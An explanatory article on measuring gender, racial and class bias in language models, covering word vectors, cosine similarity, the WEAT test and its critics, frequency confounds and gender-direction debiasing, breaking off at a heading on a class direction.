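# Measuring gender, racial and class bias in language-model text with word embeddings and distributional tests, and rebalancing the training data

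## Word vectors, generated text and the meaning of bias

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model describes or treats people according to their gender, race, class or other group. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. In that text, women, racial minorities and poor people tend to appear less often than others, in fewer roles or alongside more negative words. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, have spent about a decade trying to measure how much of this pattern models reproduce. Some of them compare word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Others count what appears in the text a model generates. Both approaches require statistics and a definition of bias, and the definition has proved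 harder to work out.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. That is the definition Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook. In their example the model receives "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. (The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

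The model learns its probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next word at each position in an enormous body of text, or corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable in that context. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. Models learn grammar, facts and social habits through this same process. One of the textbook's examples is a sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". A model trained on this sentence often enough may come to link professors with male pronouns, and the procedure doesn't distinguish a rule of English from a habit of the people who wrote the corpus.

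It matters who wrote a model's training text. Open models learn mainly from snapshots of the web, which overrepresent authors in the United States and other rich countries. Developers also filter the text before training, and the filters meant to remove toxic passages often discard harmless ones in minority dialects.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another, similar request. Developers fix this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen body of text called the fine-tuning corpus. In instruction tuning, the most common kind, the corpus holds tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, and the model learns to predict each response word by word. Later stages reward responses that people prefer or that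 a program can check. The fine-tuning corpus is a practical place to try to correct an imbalance because a team can sample, count and rewrite it far more easily than 15 trillion tokens of web text.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a language model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). The model learns these numbers from the words that appear around the token. Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a vegetable like spinach, because spinach appears in similar contexts. This guess relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings.

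The simplest embedding is a row of counts. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer", occur within four words of a target word in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets the vector (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). Word2vec, a program from 2013, replaces the counts with a short vector of perhaps 300 numbers. It starts from random values, then goes through the corpus and moves each word's vector closer to those of the words found near it and away from those of words picked at random. The individual dimensions no longer have a clear meaning, but words used in similar ways still have vectors that are close together.

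The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling v to (6, 8) leaves the cosine unchanged, because the dot product and the length of v both double. Without dividing by length, common words would look close to everything, because their count vectors are longer than those of rare words. The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). In the Wikipedia counts, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information"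 and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Two words can have a high cosine without occurring side by side, because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Wrote" and "remarked", for example, may rarely share a sentence. The results also depend on the window size the researcher chooses. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window is two words on each side, but characters and things from the Harry Potter books when it is five. Word2vec also starts from random values, so two runs on the same corpus can give different results. Jurafsky and Martin recommend averaging over several runs on resampled documents before drawing conclusions about a corpus.

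Word2vec produces static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. Newer models produce contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "mouse" depends on the sentence.

### Four things called bias

In 2020, papers on "bias" often used the word for different things. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in systems for written text, 54 of them on embeddings, and classified each by the harm it cited as motivation and the harm its method addressed. On racial bias alone, they found studies of how close names lie to pleasant words in a vector space, how sentences containing those names score for sentiment, and how offensive a classifier rates tweets in African-American English. The first two kinds of study concern the people a text mentions,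 while the third concerns the people who write it. About a third of the papers gave no ethical reason for their concern, and often cited system performance instead.

The first of four complaints worth keeping separate is that text mentions a group too rarely. A count can be too low only relative to some standard. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure, which is closely related to rare mention, as playing something down relative to an alternative that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. The definition also requires a statement of what the text should reflect. For example, a summary that omits people's nationalities erases nothing if the original never gave them. In studies that count people, the alternative is a reference distribution, the shares of each group with which the researcher compares the text. If women make up 30% of the engineers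 in a set of generated stories, that is too few against equal shares but too many against a workforce in which 20% of engineers are women, and no calculation can determine which standard to use.

A text can also mention a group often and tie it to stereotyped traits. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) describe stereotyping as language that presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some trait, even a flattering or neutral one, as the mark of a real member. Blodgett and colleagues had counted only negative generalisations, so their definition excludes a sentence that praises all members of a minority for their diligence. The broader definition seems better for measurement because it lets a researcher record the stereotype and its tone separately.

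The third complaint is about tone, where a text describes one group less favourably than another. The extreme form is abuse, which Corvi and colleagues classify as "demeaning". Milder cases, such as fainter praise in a reference letter, are harder to spot in a single text and may show up only in an average over many texts.

The fourth concerns decisions. A system that ranks job applicants may place equally qualified people lower because of their group. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, distinguish direct discrimination, where the system responds to group membership itself, from indirect discrimination, where it responds to a stand-in, as a postcode can be for race.

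Rare mention, stereotyping and unfavourable description are representational harms, which concern how a system portrays people. Worse decisions are allocational harms, which concern what people get, such as a job or a loan. The two can be linked, because a recruiter's software might act on a stereotype, but measuring the portrayal does not measure the decision. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, thirty named allocational harm among their motives and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to be justified by hypothetical effects on hiring that had not been tested. Blodgett and colleagues argued that representational harms deserve study in their own right, and asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

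Researchers have cited the survey more than 1,400 times in under five years, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), but practice has changed less than the citations suggest. That paper, a ten-year literature review, found that researchers still conceive of bias narrowly and mostly as a matter of gender. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reviewed 20 recent papers and found that a quarter gave no concrete definition of bias and only 45% gave clear ethical reasons for their choices. Twenty papers is a small sample, but *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025) makes the same complaint about "bias" and several other terms.

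Researchers also disagree about what "bias" means. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, uses the word in a morally neutral sense. The post announced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a measure of how closely two sets of words lie to two others, and was written by the test's developers. In their sense, bias includes prejudices, associations that reflect facts such as the share of women in an occupation, and harmless associations such as the link between flowers and pleasantness. Blodgett and colleagues hold that studying bias always involves judging some behaviour harmful. On either view, a cosine can show that an association exists, but someone still has to argue that it does harm.

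### How text signals a group

To compare groups, a researcher needs words that stand for them. For gender, English has pronouns and kinship terms. Gallegos and colleagues quote test sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", or in "dad" or "mom". These pairs are convenient because swapping the words changes little else. However, the pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women, and the pronoun "they" is hard to use for counting mentions of such people because it usually refers to several people.

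English pronouns do not mark race. Researchers can use group labels such as "Black" and "white", but writers often leave the race of white people unstated, so the labels miss many of the people in a text. Researchers commonly use lists of first names that are more frequent in one group instead, such as "Leroy" and "Shaniqua" versus "Brad" and "Courtney", although a name may suggest class as well as race. Dialect is another signal, but it indicates the race of the writer or speaker more than that of the person described.

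Class is the hardest of the three to infer from text. Researchers look for words about income ("wealthy", "penniless"), education ("graduate", "dropout") and occupation ("surgeon", "cleaner"). These markers can conflict, as with a poor graduate, and many of the words have other meanings or associations. "Poor" also means "bad", and a static embedding gives both senses one vector. "Nurse" is associated with gender as well as class. A score built on such words may therefore measure several things at once, and its meaning depends on which words are chosen.

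### Effect sizes and permutation tests

A distribution lists the possible outcomes and the share of each. The next-word probabilities above are one example. Another is a tally in which 60% of characters are men, 35% are women and the rest have no stated gender. Researchers often ask whether two groups have different distributions of some score, and whether a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

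In an invented example, a model writes six reference letters, three for candidates with men's names and three for candidates with women's names, and a researcher counts the words that praise ability. The men's letters have 8, 6 and 4 such words and the women's have 6, 3 and 3, so the averages are 6 and 4, a difference of 2. Whether that difference is large depends on how much the letters vary anyway. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is also 2 for these six scores. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 1.0. The effect size has no units, so the researcher can compare it with one computed from cosines. By convention, effect sizes near 0.2 are considered small and those above 0.8 large.

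A permutation test checks whether luck could explain the difference. It assumes that the names made no difference, so the labels "man" and "woman" are arbitrary and any three of the six letters could have carried the men's names. There are 20 ways to choose three letters from six. In 3 of them, including the real one, the "men's" letters come out ahead by 2 or more. The p-value is therefore 3/20, or 0.15, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the labels did not matter. With larger samples, the computer tries thousands of random reshuffles instead of every possible one.

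Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the result from these six letters is not significant, despite the large effect. If the researcher collected twelve letters and every score appeared twice, 35 of the 924 possible splits would match or beat the real one, giving a p-value of about 0.04. The effect size would hardly change. Because the p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, even a trivial difference can be significant in a very large study. The p-value is also not the probability that the model is free of bias. It applies only to the letters or words sampled, and a different list of names might give another result.

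### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

An intrinsic measure of bias uses a model's internals, either its vectors or the probabilities it assigns to words. One example is the cosine between the vectors for "engineer" and "he". An extrinsic measure uses the text the model writes or the decisions it makes, for example by counting the male engineers in a thousand generated stories.

Researchers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Gallegos and colleagues point out that some apply "intrinsic" to any bias in a pretrained model and "extrinsic" to bias that appears after fine-tuning for a task. Gallegos and colleagues prefer to sort measures by whether they use embeddings, probabilities or generated text. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic is also unclear in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, where Abramski, Rossetti and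 Stella (2025) prompt a model for word associations and treat the answers as evidence of its internal structure.

Part of their reason is that companies selling the largest models usually let outsiders send prompts and read replies, but not inspect embeddings. An outside auditor of such a model has to work from its output, so the choice of prompts becomes part of the measurement.

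## The 2017 word embedding association test for gender and race

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times. In ten comparisons, vectors learned from web pages showed the same preferences and stereotypes that psychologists had found in people. *Science* published the paper in 2017, and WEAT became the most common test of association in static embeddings. Most critics accept that the vectors contain such associations, but object that the WEAT score can be large for reasons that have little to do with prejudice.

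### The Implicit Association Test and its critics

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. A person sorts words into categories as fast as possible, using two keys. In one round of the race version, white names and pleasant words share one key, while Black names and unpleasant words share the other. A later round reverses the pairing. If the person sorts faster in the first arrangement, psychologists infer that they associate pleasantness more strongly with white names than with Black names. The method is appealing because it doesn't rely on people reporting their own attitudes, which they may hide or not know.

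Psychologists have argued for two decades about how much an Implicit Association Test (IAT) score reveals about the person who took the test. The case for the IAT rests largely on *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis led by Greenwald that covered 184 samples and 14,900 people. It found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Questionnaires averaged a higher 0.361 but did less well on socially sensitive topics. Later estimates for the IAT are lower. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) put the correlation at 0.079 across 250 outcomes, which means IAT scores explained less than 1% of the variation in them. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that the tests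 measure anything implicit.

In 2015 Greenwald and two other leading proponents of the IAT, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek, agreed with critics that its measurement problems make it "problematic to use to classify persons as likely to engage in discrimination" (quoted in the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy*). Researchers from both sides then ran a joint study of 2,114 white Americans. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) found that the IAT and similar tests explained about 2.5% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour beyond what questionnaires explained. Questionnaires explained about 45%. These figures come from models that correct for measurement error, so they are not directly comparable with the raw correlations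 above.

One long-standing objection to the IAT is that it picks up what people know about their culture, whether or not they believe it. That is a serious problem for a test of individuals, but it matters less for word vectors, because Caliskan and colleagues wanted to measure the associations in a culture's text. The IAT's weak link to behaviour is more relevant. If IAT scores poorly predict who will discriminate, then a match between WEAT and the IAT is not evidence that software built on the vectors will discriminate.

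### How WEAT computes its score

A WEAT begins with four lists of words. The target words, X and Y, stand for the groups under comparison, such as men's names and women's names. The attribute words, A and B, stand for two contrasting ideas, such as career and family. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer, on average, to the words in A than to those in B. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' total scores:

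S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of totals and divides by the spread:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The p-value comes from a permutation test on the target words, in which each split (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) divides them into two equal groups:

p = share of splits for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

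In an invented example with four target words, "John" and "Paul" score 0.12 and 0.08 for career over family, and "Amy" and "Lisa" score −0.10 and −0.14. The test statistic is the difference between the group sums, 0.20 − (−0.24) = 0.44. The effect size is the difference between the group means, 0.10 − (−0.12) = 0.22, divided by the standard deviation of all four scores. The squared distances of the scores from their overall mean, −0.01, add up to 0.05. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.112, and so an effect size of 1.97. Dividing by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.129, and an effect size of 1.70. The published formula doesn't specify which standard deviation to use, and the choice changes the effect size noticeably when the lists are this short.

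Both effect sizes are near the maximum, which is 2 when the WEAT effect size is calculated with the population standard deviation. The limit exists because the denominator includes the gap between the groups as well as the variation within them. Cohen's d, the usual effect size in psychology, divides only by the variation within groups and has no maximum. The two measures are nearly equal for small differences, but a WEAT effect size of 1.81 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 4.

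The division also removes the scale of the original scores. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives an example in which "he" and "man" score 0.5 and 0.3, and "woman" and "she" score −0.6 and −0.3. These associations are several times stronger than those in the invented case, yet the effect size is again about 1.9. A large WEAT effect size means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, but the associations themselves may be weak.

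### Words as the sample

Four words can form two labelled pairs in six ways. For the scores above, the six test statistics are 0.44, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.44. None exceeds the observed 0.44, so the formula gives a p-value of zero. Zero can't be right, because chance alone would produce the observed split one time in six. The paper's prose describes the probability of an "observed (or greater)" difference, which would make the p-value 1/6, or 0.17. A test with two words in each group can't reach significance, however extreme the scores. Three words in each group allow 20 splits and a minimum p-value of exactly 0.05. Eight in each group, a common size in the published tests, allow 12,870 splits.

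The permutation test reshuffles words, so the sample consists of words. Caliskan and colleagues write, "The 'subjects' in our experiments are words, not people." This difference from the IAT is easy to miss because both tests report effect sizes. The IAT on gender and careers had 38,797 participants and an effect size of 0.72. The corresponding WEAT used eight men's names and eight women's names, and its effect size was 1.81. The first figure describes variation among people and the second describes variation among 16 names, so comparing them can't show that the web is more sexist than the people who took the IAT.

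For the same reason, a larger corpus doesn't enlarge the sample, though it may make each vector more reliable. The p-value also treats the vectors as fixed, so it can't show whether a different corpus, or a second training run on the same one, would produce the same result.

### Flowers, names and careers

Caliskan and colleagues used vectors from GloVe, a program that builds static embeddings from counts of how often words occur near each other. GloVe's developers had already trained these vectors on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages containing 840 billion tokens. The collection has 2.2 million distinct tokens, each with a vector of 300 numbers. Using ready-made vectors left the researchers with fewer choices that could affect the results.

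In the first comparison, a harmless one, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words such as "caress" and "rainbow", relative to unpleasant words such as "filth" and "vomit", with an effect size of 1.50. With the same pleasant and unpleasant words, European American names were closer than African American names to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41.

Caliskan and colleagues then repeated the race test with names from a hiring experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the GloVe vectors, these names gave an effect size of 1.50 with the original attribute words and 1.28 with a shorter list. Linking this result to hiring assumes, as Caliskan and colleagues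 state, that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview.

Men's names lay closer than women's names to career words, relative to family words, with an effect size of 1.81, the largest of any test. Two further tests used school subjects as the targets and male and female words as the attributes. Mathematics and science words were each more strongly associated with male words than arts words were, with effect sizes of 1.06 and 1.24. When the researchers repeated the experiments on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, every effect was again large and statistically significant, so the results are not specific to GloVe or to one corpus.

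Caliskan and colleagues also concluded that if a program can acquire these associations from text alone, people might acquire them from language too, and that researchers should rule out this simple explanation of prejudice before proposing a more complex one. The results fit this explanation and the reverse, that prejudiced people write prejudiced text, equally well. Researchers can't separate the two using a single snapshot of the web.

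### Occupations and the share of women

Some associations in text reflect facts. To measure this, Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which scores one word at a time and needs no second target group:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

They computed this score for 50 occupations, with female words as A and male words as B, and compared it with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both men and women use, such as "Kelly" and "Jamie", the score's correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

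The data for both tests needed cleaning. The vectors cover only single words, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations they couldn't shorten this way. Some names, like "Will", are also ordinary words, so the researchers removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least like those of other names.

The strong correlation of 0.90 means that occupations with more women tend to have vectors closer to female words, which makes the gender results harder to interpret as pure prejudice. But the correlation would be the same if the corpus exaggerated every occupation's imbalance by the same factor, so it isn't evidence that the text gets the proportions right. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite earlier work that found large exaggerations of this kind. Whether text should match the workforce at all is a separate question.

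### What a relative score hides

A WEAT score compares two groups' associations but doesn't show which set of words either group is closer to. The published version of the paper includes an age test in which names typical of young people have a stronger association with pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than names typical of old people, with an effect size of 1.21. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, reran all ten tests on the same GloVe vectors and found that both sets of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

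Their method, the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), reports results at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 gives each target group T its own effect size. For every attribute word x, the researcher first computes u(T, x), the mean cosine between x and all the words in T. Then:

d(T) = [mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over A and B together

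The permutation test at this level reshuffles the attribute words because there is only one target group. Level 3 lists the average cosines themselves. The table below gives the Level 1 and Level 2 results for six of the ten tests. A positive number in the last two columns means the group is closer to the first attribute, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Target groups (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | WEAT | X alone | Y alone |
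|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 1.23* | 0.83* | −0.05 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |

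Only two of the five tests show the pattern people usually have in mind, with each group significantly closer to a different attribute. One compares flowers with insects, and the other compares musical instruments with weapons. None of the tests about social groups shows this pattern.

The career result comes almost entirely from women's names. Their average cosine is 0.23 with family words and 0.09 with career words, while men's names are about equally close to both (0.16 and 0.18). The result is therefore better summarized as an association between women's names and family than as one between men's names and careers. In the mathematics test, a difference of 0.01 in each group's average cosines produces an effect size above 1.

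In the race test, African American names have average cosines of −0.01 with pleasant words and 0.00 with unpleasant ones, so they have almost no relation to either list. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few uses of the names. Neither group's own effect size is significant. European American names are still relatively closer to pleasant words in these vectors, but the effect size of 1.41 between the groups is not evidence that African American names lie close to unpleasant words.

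The same ambiguity affects studies of change over time. Wolfe and colleagues applied the mathematics and arts test to vectors trained on books from each decade since the 1810s. The WEAT score fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. At Level 2, neither subject had a significant association with either gender in any decade from the 1940s on, so the rise is not clear evidence that an old stereotype returned. In CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space, adding a prompt to the words changed the race score from 1.05 to −1.20, although images of white people and of Black people both lay closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones with and without the prompt.

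### Rare names and common words

The near-zero cosines of African American names point to a further problem, that a word's position in an embedding depends partly on how common the word is. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* that word frequency could account for an apparently strong racial result.

Researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to test whether WEAT could detect local racism. Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers first trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all areas. For each area, they then trained a separate copy further on 500,000 local tweets, ran WEAT with Caliskan and colleagues' names and attribute words, and averaged the scores over five repetitions.

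Areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores also had higher average bias on the race IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. The scores correlated significantly with four other measures too, including racial resentment in surveys and residential segregation, and all five relationships held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. However, three of the five were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Areas with more anti-Black language according to WEAT had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation.

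The researchers then controlled only for the share of Black names among all the test names that appeared in an area's tweets. None of the five relationships remained significant, and the one with the IAT fell to 0.06. Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so the WEAT score rises regardless of the residents' attitudes.

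The evidence that name frequency explains everything is somewhat mixed. The coefficient for segregation was −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency, though it was no longer significant with name frequency. The fall in the IAT result is more convincing. Van Loon and colleagues also note that Wolfe and WEAT co-developer Caliskan reported in 2021 that measured bias against minority names varies with how often those names occur.

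Gender scores have a similar weakness, because they depend partly on how often a word occurs. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored the vocabulary of English Wikipedia with Caliskan and colleagues' male and female words, and found that common words tended to lean male. They then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five separate times and trained new vectors on each version. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but makes its neighbours meaningless, so a sound measure should find no bias. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still leaned male, with large effect sizes. The likely reason is that the male and female words themselves differ in frequency. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million.

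Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure computed directly from co-occurrence counts. For a word x, it is the logarithm of P(x | A) / P(x | B), where P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near one of the words in A. If A contains female words and B male words, and "nurse" is twice as likely to appear near the female words, its score is log 2. In the shuffled text, the scores leaned slightly male but did not clearly depend on word frequency. The measure only counts words that occur near each other, so it misses the associations that embeddings capture between words that appear in similar contexts.

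If all common words lean toward one set of attributes, that lean should largely cancel out in a full WEAT, provided the two groups of target words are about equally common. It won't cancel if one group's names are much rarer, as African American names probably are in Common Crawl. Neither study repeated the GloVe race test with names matched for frequency, so it is unclear how much of the 1.41 effect size is due to the rarity of the names.

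### Choosing the words

Word frequency also affects WEAT scores, because the cosine divides by vector length and common words have longer vectors, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) note in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. Suppose "door" has a vector of length 1 and the same dot product, 2, with both "male" and "female". By their definition "door" is unbiased, since it is no more strongly associated with one word than the other in the text. If the vector for "male" has length 4 and the vector for "female" has length 5, the cosines are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/5 = 0.4, and "door" gets a male score of 0.1. Under idealised assumptions about how word2vec and GloVe learn, they prove that an unbiased word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. Pairs like "man" and "woman" have fairly similar frequencies in most corpora, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant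 words may not.

Second, they argue that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing the right words. WEAT scores "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero.

This example is weaker evidence than it appears. With one word in each target group, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words, because the difference between the two scores is twice their standard deviation. The p-value is zero because the observed split wasn't counted. Only two splits exist, so the lowest meaningful p-value is 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT for sets of words, and Wolfe and colleagues give eight words as the minimum for representing a concept. The reversal between the two pairs of attribute words is still a problem, because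 no statistical test can determine which pair measures gender better.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), which takes the dot product of a word's vector with a single gender direction and so avoids dividing by the lengths of the attribute vectors. They argued that RIPA is also more robust to the choice of words. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested that claim on 320 professions. They scored each profession with ten gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and checked whether the pairs agreed on which professions leaned male. Agreement was 0.45 for WEAT's word score and 0.42 for RIPA, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way across all ten pairs.

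"Surgeon" leans male under RIPA with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Under WEAT's word score with "she" and "he", "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female. Zhang and colleagues used one pair at a time, which is a harsher test than most uses of WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues averaged over eight male and eight female words, which should prevent some of these reversals. But the reversals make it hard to trust a score for a single profession, and RIPA does no better than WEAT, which it was meant to replace.

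Comparisons between corpora need similar care. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, studied another score that uses a gender direction. The score fell towards zero as they added dimensions to the vectors, and the ranking of the corpora sometimes changed too. When they resampled the word lists, an apparent difference in bias between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was no longer significant.

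### Averages treated as data

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to a more basic step in the calculation. WEAT treats each association score s(w, A, B) as a single observation, even though it is an average over many cosines. A name with a score of 0.12 might lie slightly closer to every career word, or very close to two of them and far from the rest, but the significance test ignores this variation. The permutation test reshuffles the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so it doesn't account for how another list of career words might have changed the score. In simulations with no bias built in, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak easily obtained results similar to those that researchers had taken as signs of bias.

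Their alternative is a Bayesian model that treats each cosine between two words as a separate observation and estimates a range of plausible values for each association. They also add two control lists, one of neutral words and one of words that describe people without any obvious stereotype. With word lists about religion, gender and race from earlier research, the ranges were fairly wide, and stereotyped words were not much closer to the groups than the control words about people were. Ordinary words about people may lie closer to names than words for objects do. The original WEAT has no control lists, so a researcher using it can't tell this general closeness from a stereotype.

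## Social class measured as a direction in word vectors

Besides comparing lists of words, as WEAT does, researchers can draw a line through the vector space from one idea to its opposite, such as from poor to rich, and measure where any other word falls along it. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) used this method to trace ideas about social class through a century of American books. The method builds on earlier research on gender, and it still measures gender better than class.

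### The gender direction and its removal

Word vectors can complete analogies by subtraction. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" gives nearly the same vector as "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that this difference is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers called 29 of the pairs stereotyped, including "nurse" and "surgeon".

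A direction based on a single pair of words, such as "man" and "woman", is unreliable because "man" can also mean humanity or serve as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each, and found the direction that best accounted for all ten differences, which they call the gender direction. To check the general idea, they ranked occupations along the simpler line between "he" and "she" and compared the ranking with crowd workers' ratings of which jobs were stereotypically male or female. The rank correlation was 0.51.

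Counting phrases would have been misleading here. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already expect. The vector for "nurse" reflects all the contexts in which the word appears, and it lies closer to the female words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the association. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector for a word w that should be neutral is:

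w′ = w − (w · g) g

The program then rescales w′ to length 1. A further step adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

The treatment removes the gender direction as intended, but most of the stereotype remains. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had a program sort their treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before treatment. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because subtracting one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. Gonen and Goldberg also reran three of Caliskan and colleagues' gender tests on the treated vectors, using first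 names to represent gender, and all three results were still statistically significant.

Subject matter probably explains some of the clustering. The most male-leaning words included "rookie" and "training camp", and sports words would group together even without a stereotype. But a program that screens résumés could use such clusters to favour men without seeing the word "he", and Gonen and Goldberg worry about this kind of discrimination. They think the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but doesn't fully determine it.

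### From rich and poor to a class direction

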